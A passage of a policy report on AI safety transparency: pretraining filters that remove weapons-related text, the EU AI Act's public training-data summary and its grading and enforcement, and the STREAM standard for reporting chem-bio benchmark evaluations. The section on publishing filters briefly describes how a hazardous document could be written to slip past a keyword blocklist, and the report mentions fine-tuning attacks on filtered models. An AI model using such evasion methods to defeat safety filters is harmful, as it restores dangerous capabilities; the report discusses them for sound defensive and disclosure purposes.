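| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

Even at these seemingly good rates, 50,000 hazardous documents remain and the developer has discarded about 10 million harmless ones, so only about one in twelve removed documents was hazardous. Nobody may notice the loss of the harmless documents if they are spread evenly across the web, but the model could become much less useful to doctors if most of them are about virology and public health.

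The developer could lower the threshold. If that raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 5%, only 10,000 hazardous documents would remain, but the filter would remove about 50 million harmless ones. Which setting is better depends on how much damage the remaining documents can do, which the error rates alone don't measure. A control model can help by showing how much the finished model learned from those documents.

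Recall is also hard to measure. In the original example, about one kept document in 20,000 is hazardous, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would probably find none. The developer could instead focus the review on documents that scored just below the threshold, or plant known hazardous documents in the data and count how many the filter catches. Planted documents test only the kinds of text the developer thought to include, so a report should describe them along with the result.

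### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. They gave an F1 score to every classifier except one that searched for names on a list. The score combines precision and recall into a single number with a maximum of 1.

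Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with rules about what to flag, scored highest, at 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers scanned the data with a much smaller fine-tuned model, which had scored 0.94. They also tried having Sonnet check that model's decisions. Surprisingly, the resulting models did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of the intended effect. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. An error rate can evidently mislead readers who don't know what text the developer measured it on.

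Deep Ignorance settled on the small classifier alone and trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The paper found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities.

By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the advantage on multiple-choice questions and 84% of it on cloze questions. The two studies used different questions and models, so this doesn't prove that one filter was better. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien described the results as similar, which fits their direction better than their size.

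The two accounts together suggest what a model report could disclose about a filter:

| Field | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Proxy knowledge in WMDP-Bio | Information on four types of weapon |
| Method | Blocklist and classifier, with code | Six methods described, one chosen |
| Threshold | 0.0105 | 0.939 |
| Training phases covered | Pretraining and annealing | Pretraining |
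| Amount removed | Percentages for each phase | Not stated |
| Error rates | Blocklist tested on labelled documents | F1 scores on synthetic documents |
| Harmless text removed | Examples by source, no overall rate | Not stated |
| Control model | Yes, 6.9 billion parameters | Yes, "medium" size |
| Effect on target knowledge | Scores with and without filtering | Scores with and without filtering |
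| Effect on other abilities | Four general benchmarks | Science, mathematics, code, prose and general knowledge |
| Resistance to attack | Prompts, fine-tuning and supplied text | Left to future work |
| Computing cost | 0.61% to 0.83% of training | Not stated |

A company filling in these fields should also state which released models used the filter. Chen and colleagues don't connect their filter to any version of Claude, so a customer who reads that Anthropic used "classification" on Claude Sonnet 5.5's data can't assume that the word refers to this classifier, or that the measured effect applies to that model.

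### Does publishing a filter weaken it?

Publishing a detailed account of a filter could help people get round it, but only in a limited way. Someone who knew the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, could write a dangerous document with only one blocked term in it, so that it never reached the classifier, and a future model might learn from it. But that person would already need to have the dangerous knowledge, and would have to wait for a developer to collect the page and train on it. Anyone who wants to add knowledge to an open-weight model can fine-tune it without knowing how the filter worked.

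This is still a reason to keep the full list of terms private. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms, but a company could describe how it made its list without printing any. The number of terms, the source of the examples and the overall error rates would do little to help someone get a document past the filter.

The removed documents are more sensitive. In the hypothetical example, one document in 1,000 was hazardous before filtering, but about one in twelve of the removed documents was. Publishing that collection would save an attacker most of the searching. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution, even though the material they filtered for was fairly harmless, and blacked out parts of the prompts they had used to identify risky text. Because they built their data from public sources and released the filtering code, someone with enough computing power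 could probably still reconstruct much of the collection.

In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how useful the removed material would be to an attacker. They fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the removed documents that their classifier had scored highest. With the same amount of text, this attack was weaker than fine-tuning on the WMDP papers, particularly on cloze questions. In this case, an attacker would do better with papers that researchers can already obtain on request.

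That is only modest reassurance for a company filtering real weapons information. O'Brien and colleagues expect the attack to be stronger with access to all the removed documents. An attacker may also have no expert-made collection of truly dangerous papers to use instead, in which case the removed documents could be the best source available.

Partial disclosure avoids most of these problems. The developer can publish the amount removed, the overall error rates, the control results and the cost, while withholding the terms and documents. Some statistics are also sensitive. Revealing that a filter caught 99% of documents on one pathogen and 60% on another would show attackers which pathogen the model is more likely to know about, so a company might share that breakdown only with an outside body. Chen and colleagues have already published a threshold and control results for a filter aimed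 at real weapons. Adding the percentage of documents removed would probably not have helped anyone build one.

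## The European Union's public summary of training data

O'Brien and colleagues documented their filter voluntarily, and OpenAI was free to keep GPT-4's training data secret. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required developers who release a new model there to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" (Article 53(1)(d)). The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces this rule.

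A properly completed summary would reveal more about the sources of a model's data than most model reports do. But it would reveal very little about safety filters, because the Commission designed it mainly for copyright holders and others whose rights the training might affect.

### Who must publish, and when

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the duty covers every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, is one that can do many kinds of tasks. The Act exempts some open-source developers from other documentation duties, but not from this one.

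A provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. For models released before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it or fine companies until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

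Providers that keep training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its legal provider has to describe only the data it added. One summary can cover several models only if their separate summaries would be identical.

### What the template asks

| Subject | What the provider must disclose |
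|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and its type |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled data | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
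| User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with the model or data from its other services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures to respect them |
| Illegal content | A general description of measures to avoid or remove it |

The ranges are very wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on 550 billion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 9 trillion. Open Future, a European think tank that had drafted its own version of the template, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the AI Office kept the think tank's categories but required less detail.

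The questions about crawlers are more demanding. Providers must describe how their crawlers treat paywalls, password-protected sites and robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. Large companies must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, so one that scraped 20 million domains would list 2 million. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower.

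Because the list ranks domains by the amount of content, it favours large websites. A newspaper would probably find its name there, but a novelist with a small personal site probably wouldn't. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. However, *EU Releases AI Training Data Template* (2025), by the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that providers are not obliged to answer.

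### Where a safety filter would go

The template's only compulsory question about removing harmful material concerns illegal content. It lists blacklists, keywords and classifiers as example methods, the same kinds of tool that O'Brien and colleagues used. But the question covers only material that is illegal under EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. A bomb-making manual might count as terrorist content, but a scientific paper on how a virus spreads is legal, so a developer that removes thousands of such papers to make its model safer doesn't have to mention this in its answer.

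Even for illegal content, the template has no field for the filter's threshold, the amount removed, the error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model. A statement that the provider uses keyword lists and classifiers would probably count as a "general description".

Readers also can't use the other answers to work out how much data was removed. Providers must report the size of the data after processing, not before, and a filtered copy of a public dataset counts as the same dataset. Two developers could therefore both list Common Crawl even if one had removed 8% of it as hazardous and the other had removed nothing. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach" to choosing that part. On a generous reading, this includes a safety filter, but the provider doesn't have to give any numbers.

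These omissions follow from the summary's purpose. The European Commission says the summary is meant to serve interests in copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, scientific research and fair competition. Researchers are supposed to be able to study the "potential risks and harms" of the training data, but the Commission also chose to keep confidential precisely how providers curate it. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticises mandates of this kind for leaving developers' practices, standards and reasons hidden. Safety filtering is one such practice. A developer can still describe its filter in full, because the template ends with an optional field for other information about data processing.

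### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The most detailed public assessment of the summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by two of the lab's researchers and a colleague at Mozilla, sets out the scoring method. It breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. Each check earns 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied by a weight for its importance.

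The checks measure six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade. The researchers calculate both for each of eight parts of the summary, average the parts, and convert the results into letters from A+ to F. They skip questions that don't apply to a model. They count optional questions as compulsory, because they want to reward providers who disclose more than the minimum.

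Blankvoort and colleagues first applied the method in January 2026 and found only five documents to grade. The Swiss AI Initiative's document for its Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft intended the document as its legally required summary.

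These grades mainly measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 100% for transparency on six of the eight parts, partly because it trained only on licensed data and the template requires very little information about such data. Apertus scored 100% on the part that includes illegal content, although that part doesn't require an error rate. A grader who has only the summary can't tell whether it is true.

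The scoring has its own weaknesses. One researcher graded each document and the other then checked the grades, so the fact that they recorded no disagreements is weaker evidence that the grades are reliable than agreement between two independent sets of grades would be. The published totals also don't match the stated method. For Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the usefulness scores for the separate parts average about 70%, but Blankvoort and colleagues give a total of 86%. The difference is big enough to change the letter grade, so small gaps between providers don't mean much.

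### Thirty-nine summaries, twenty missing

Large developers were slow to publish their summaries. In January, Maximilian Gahntz and his co-authors found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By July, Maynard, who keeps an independent count on a personal blog, had found summaries on the official template for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

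The AI Accountability Lab published its next assessment, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The lab said it had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them. It judged that another 20 models needed a summary and didn't have one. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab concluded that most providers were "trying to box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". The AI Office has not publicly endorsed that conclusion.

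Some of the wording the lab objects to is so vague that it is almost useless. The lab paraphrases Anthropic as disclosing that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open when the company collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used that method for this model. xAI's summary for Grok doesn't mention child sexual abuse material in its answer on illegal content, although the template names that material.

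Other answers were incomplete. Many providers listed Common Crawl without the version, although each version contains pages collected at a different time. Mistral didn't identify its crawlers, which makes it harder for websites to block them. According to the lab, no provider had listed the domains it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary doesn't show whether Reddit was among its sources.

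Google published single documents for families of models, under labels such as "Gemma/Gemini Pro family". The lab argues that Google trained the models in these families in significantly different ways. If so, a reader can't tell which data went into which model, and the Commission's condition for sharing a summary probably isn't met. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, which often showed important differences.

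Many of the documents were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The lab found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. This makes the count of missing summaries less certain, because some that the lab couldn't find may exist.

The count also depends on how the lab interprets the law. The lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepts that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is a modified version of Luna, but it plans to treat modified versions as separate models in future.

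By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of results, had grown to include 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models for which the lab could find no summary. Those 46 included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose model card mentions a filter for hazardous biology.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
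| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to small developers, many of whom release open models. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. That is a convincing reply to complaints about the workload, but it doesn't answer the complaint that disclosure does more harm to a large company, which has secrets to protect, than to a project that already publishes its data.

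### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks with providers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of these concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in the informal talks. If that is right, a company already talking to the office would not have received the second kind of request, however vague its summary was.

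Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) differs slightly, giving "more than thirty" as the total for both subjects. The Commission has not named the companies, so it isn't clear how many had to explain a missing summary. A provider that sends misleading or incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers aren't sufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

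In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies, and noted that a request doesn't establish a violation. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the investigation into summaries was still under way. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision against any provider over its summary or fined one.

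Rights holders have few ways to speed this up. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about Article 53. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file them through a separate channel, but rights holders can't use it unless they also build such products. The Commission directs rights holders to mediation and the courts instead.

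The Commission is also considering changes to copyright law. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a consultation, open until 3 November, on options that include stricter record-keeping, independent audits and a presumption that a provider used a work unless the provider can show otherwise. The presumption could make it riskier for providers to withhold information about their training data than to disclose it. The Commission has stressed that these are options under discussion, not its preferred plans.

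### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The providers' public explanations have been brief. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reports that companies also cited technical complexity and said they couldn't trace every source precisely. That excuse is plausible for an old dataset, and the Commission lets providers of models released before August 2025 explain gaps in their records. It is much less convincing for a new model whose developer knew about the duty.

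Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a competitor could learn something from a ranked list of a developer's sources, particularly if it included obscure sites with unusually good text. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) replies that the lists would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the major developers train on more or less the same public data. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this without the lists. Still, much of a developer's skill is in how it processes the raw text, such as Reflection AI's quality filters for Beam, and the template does not require developers to disclose their filtering rules or the proportions of the final mix.

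Fear of lawsuits probably matters at least as much, because a publisher that found its domain on a provider's list would have useful evidence for a copyright claim. But this can't justify leaving the list out, since the summary is meant to help people enforce their rights. Blankvoort and colleagues add that privacy regulators need the information to assess whether a model may have learned from sensitive data, and that researchers need it to understand what goes into these models.

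Providers have a stronger argument when they point out how little detail the law requires. Under Recital 107, the passage of the Act that explains the summary's purpose, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The template doesn't call for individual works, and some of the lab's low marks may reflect optional questions left blank. Even the domain list requirement is slightly ambiguous. The European Commission describes the list in the notice as a summary in "narrative form", while the template calls for the names themselves and suggests a downloadable file. A provider could reasonably ask which is correct, but neither version seems to allow it to name no domains at all.

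California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general description of the datasets used to build publicly available AI systems. They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. This requirement isn't limited to illegal content, so it comes closer to covering safety filtering than the EU requirement does, but developers can meet it without giving any amounts or error rates.

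xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech and threatens its intellectual property. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend the law as the equivalent of an ingredient label. They report that xAI lost its bid to stop enforcement in the trial court and has appealed to the 9th Circuit, a federal appeals court. Meanwhile, xAI has published summaries in Europe for some of its Grok models. It evidently thinks it can describe its data in general terms without giving away its secrets, at least at the level of detail that earned Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness.

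## STREAM, and three 2025 model reports checked against it

The EU's template covers training data but not safety tests. STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") partly fills that gap with 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 because companies were citing such benchmarks as evidence about a model's risk while omitting basic facts about how they ran them.

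In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against STREAM. Each company disclosed useful details that the others left out, but even for well-documented tests, the reports met only about half of the criteria that applied.

### What the 28 criteria cover

McCaslin and colleagues started from an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM leaves out red-teaming and studies with human volunteers, because readers need other details to judge those. It counts only what appears in the model report itself. A developer has to repeat human experts' scores on a benchmark even if the paper that introduced the benchmark gives them, so that readers can find all the evidence in one place.

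The criteria fall into six groups. Three criteria concern threat relevance, the link between a test and the harm it is supposed to warn about. A developer has to describe the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and how AI might help. In one invented example, a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree is trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and its main obstacle might be laboratory technique. Without this description, a reader could mistake a test of textbook facts for a test of practical laboratory help. The developer should also give a sample question and explain which scores would be strong evidence. In the same example, novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skills, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has them.

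Nine criteria cover how the developer built and graded the test. Every report should give the number of questions, the answer format and the source of the answer key. The other six apply to written answers, which people or another model must grade. Without these details, readers can mistake a fault in the grading for a fact about the model. Marking correct answers wrong because they use different units makes a model look safer than it is. Research cited by McCaslin and colleagues also found that grading models favour answers from their own model family.

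One of STREAM's sample passages describes an automated grader that three biologists checked on 192 of 1,920 answers. Its grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with theirs, so it ranked the answers in roughly the same order, but it could still have scored every answer ten points too high. A reader who wants to compare the score with a fixed threshold also needs the average difference between its grades and the biologists', which STREAM doesn't require.

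The elicitation group has three criteria, which cover the model version, its safeguards and the methods used to draw out its best performance. If a developer omits these details, readers may mistake a refusal or a poor result from a half-hearted test for a lack of ability. Readers also can't assume that a model does best with its safeguards off. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards on, perhaps because the training that stopped it from refusing had also damaged its abilities.

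The method of choosing among answers can also inflate a score. In another sample passage, the testers generate five answers to each question and count the best one. On a test with four options per question, random guessing would score 25% with one attempt and 76% with the best of five. An attacker who doesn't know the right answer can't choose the best of five, so this score is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

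Three criteria concern the model's performance. The developer should report suitable summary figures, often the average and the highest score, because a model that usually gives poor answers may occasionally give a dangerous one. The developer should also report results under different conditions, which makes it harder to publish only the most flattering results. Finally, it should give a measure of uncertainty, or readers may mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

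Even the model answer for that last item could mislead people. It gives an average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval matches the variation between the ten runs, so it shows how much the score would change if the same model took the same test again, but not how much it would change with different questions on the same subject. If the test had 48 questions (the number in another of the sample passages), each marked right or wrong, the choice of questions alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 14 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may confuse different kinds of performance and fail to measure uncertainty accurately. Developers should therefore explain which kind of uncertainty their interval covers.

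STREAM has five criteria for baselines, because claims that a model "outperforms experts" are easy to misread. The experts may come from the wrong field, or may have had little time and no reason to try hard, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A good baseline can be expensive. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 scientists with doctorates work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, so a single test costs up to $24,000 before bonuses.

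A developer may skip the human baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison, such as an older model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks only slightly more capable than the last and readers may not notice when the models surpass human experts.

The last five criteria cover how the developer interpreted the results. The developer should state its conclusion about the risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results, and any serious disagreements. Without this, readers can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision to release the model. In one sample passage, the company lists five warning signs, any three of which would raise the model's risk level, and shares the list with the British and American AI institutes before testing. The developer should also predict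 how much better the model might perform as people find new ways to use it over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for open-weight models.

### Minimum and full credit

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further details that earn a full point.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | One question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out | Whether it is typical of the test |
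| Number of questions | How many the model answered | If the developer used only part of a test, the original number and how it chose the part |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Human experts | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Time to consider the results | Any statement about it | A rough figure, such as the number of days |

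A developer gets no points for supplying only part of the minimum, such as the number of runs without a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues regard a set of tests as open to proper scrutiny only if the report earns full credit on every criterion that applies. That standard is probably too strict, because a reader can learn a lot from a report that omits how the graders were recruited, but very little from one that omits the number of questions.

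STREAM includes a three-page template to make reporting easier. One part covers details that apply to all the tests, such as the model versions, and the developer completes the other part for each test. Much of the template consists of sentences with alternatives, such as "Grading was / was not blinded". If the graders knew which answers came from the model, an author who fills in the template honestly has to disclose it, while an author who starts with a blank page can leave it out.

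Because the scores measure only the quality of reporting, a developer can earn full credit on some criteria by admitting that it didn't do something and explaining why. A company that never checked its automated grader against human experts could write that it ran out of time and receive the same credit as one that checked thousands of answers. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, since readers of the first company's report know to distrust the grades. But readers can't use a total score to tell which of two models is safer, or even which company ran better tests.

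### How three companies did

Reed and colleagues chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They limited themselves to one report per company and to companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. The reports came out before STREAM, so they aren't evidence of whether developers are willing to follow it. They were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had disclosed too little for a useful comparison or had published no report on their best model, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

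For most tests, two of the researchers separately compared the report with every criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did this for Gemini, for lack of time. All three then discussed the judgements and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered its objections before finalizing them.

This procedure was fairly careful, but all three researchers had helped write STREAM, and their paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed. STREAM requires developers who use human graders to report that figure.

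STREAM's 28 criteria count as 23 in this comparison because some are alternatives. For example, a developer reports on either human or automated graders. Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partly by at least one test in the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. No test met any of the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 is flattering, because it combines the best reporting on each point from three companies. Results for individual tests were much lower:

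| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Four parts of LAB-Bench, on biology research | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill by copying what another company did. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. For published benchmarks, a developer can also often take the number of questions and the experts' scores straight from the original paper.

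Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications to its six results, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. That is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. But the human experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did, as the researchers acknowledge, so Gemini's lead on that test looks bigger than it should.

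The seven criteria that nobody met include sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reports get no credit under STREAM for meeting part of a minimum, so the companies may still have disclosed something on these subjects. Many model reports, for example, describe elicitation in general terms. Anthropic usefully published a threshold for each of its tests, but didn't explain what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher risk level. OpenAI has "indicative thresholds" that it uses internally.

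Developers can reasonably reply that they need to weigh all the evidence together and can't reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative list of warning signs, published in advance, which the developer may revise if it explains why. Such a list would still make it harder for a company to see alarming results and then decide they didn't matter.

### When the answer format hides an improvement

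OpenAI's results on the Virology Capabilities Test show how a small detail can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI asked its models to choose a single answer to each question. Its new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at helping with virology experiments.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format. This format requires a model to identify every correct answer to a question, which is much harder than finding one. In this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

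| Answer format | o3 | o1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Identify all correct answers | 44% | 35% | 9 points |

The harder format can separate two similar models because a model has to judge every statement in a question correctly to get the mark. Suppose each question has five statements and a model's mistakes are independent. A model that is right about each statement 85% of the time will get 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the questions right, while one that is right 81% of the time will get 35%. The two models differ by only four points on single statements but by nine on whole questions, so a nine-point gap in this format doesn't mean that the newer model knows nine points more virology.

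Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get better scores. That is possible, but 59% would be a surprisingly low ceiling, and would suggest that something was wrong with many of the questions in that format. The tie could also be partly luck, but readers can't tell because OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for this test. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, because OpenAI used an early version of the test, so the format may not explain the whole change.

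OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not mentioning that it departed from it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide an improvement, just as it explained its changes to ProtocolQA in the same report. That warning would have helped anyone deciding whether o3 needed stronger safeguards than o1.

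### What 33 questions can show

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private benchmark, prepared by the consulting firm Deloitte, of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that the benchmark covers "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". As Reed and colleagues point out, readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether it had to give a short answer or a detailed procedure. Because the benchmark is private, readers can't look at the questions to find out.

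The small number of questions is also a problem. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. If a model scores 50% on 33 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/33), or about 8.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, in each direction, so the model's true score on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

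If the developer had decided that 60% would be alarming, a score of 50% would be little reassurance. Comparing two models is even harder. If one scored 50% and the other 70%, the interval for the difference would still include zero, assuming the two results are independent. The developer would need about 385 questions to narrow the interval for a single score of 50% to plus or minus five points.

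Running the same 33 questions a hundred times wouldn't solve this, because it would give a very precise score on those questions but no information about any others. The 33 might be enough if they covered every step the developer was worried about, since they would then be a complete list and not a sample. The developer would have to explain the choice of questions. It might also be impossible to find 385 good questions on such a specialised subject. In that case, the honest course is to publish the wide interval and rely more on other evidence.

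### Hazardous details and leaked questions

The best reason to withhold details is that they might help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards, but this applies to only a few of STREAM's criteria. Publishing a sample question about modifying a pathogen, or the prompts that got past a model's refusals, might be dangerous. The number of questions, the confidence interval and the graders' qualifications are almost never dangerous, so a developer can't leave them out for this reason.

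McCaslin and colleagues recommend blacking out the dangerous parts of a sample question. In their example, which asks for a way to enhance a pathogen, they conceal the pathogen's name, the genes and the steps in the answer, but keep the four things the answer had to include and the approximate length of the missing passages. Readers can see that the model had to write a long, detailed procedure and that the question was in the 54th percentile for difficulty. OpenAI published redacted questions in 2024, so the idea is practical. The main drawback is that readers can't check whether the answer is correct, and have to trust the developer about how difficult the question was.

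For details that can't safely appear even in part, the standard accepts third-party attestation, a statement in the report from an outside body that has seen them, and the developer loses no points for the omission. Reed and colleagues recommend the same approach for commercially valuable elicitation methods. Several developers already share details of their tests with government institutes, so the extra work would mostly be agreeing on what the institute can publish.

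Attestation is clearly better than silence, but it gives up one of the main benefits of publication, the chance that a specialist nobody thought to consult will notice a mistake. It should therefore cover only the sensitive details.

Developers may also worry that publishing questions from a private test will contaminate the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer needs to publish only one question. On the 33-question benchmark, a model that had memorised the published question would gain at most three points, which is small compared with the sampling error of 17 points. The developer could also remove that question and score later models on the other 32.

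Choosing which question to publish is the harder problem, because a company that wanted its test to seem demanding could pick the most difficult one. For full credit, STREAM requires the developer to state whether the sample question is typical. That helps, but one question still can't show how much the others vary.

### Later guidance

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard "version 1" and expected to update it, but a second version does not seem to have appeared. Their public summary still describes a standard for chemistry and biology. They thought adapting the standard to cyberattacks or to AI systems that improve themselves would be fairly simple, but nobody appears to have published such a version. There is also little public evidence that large developers have adopted the template.

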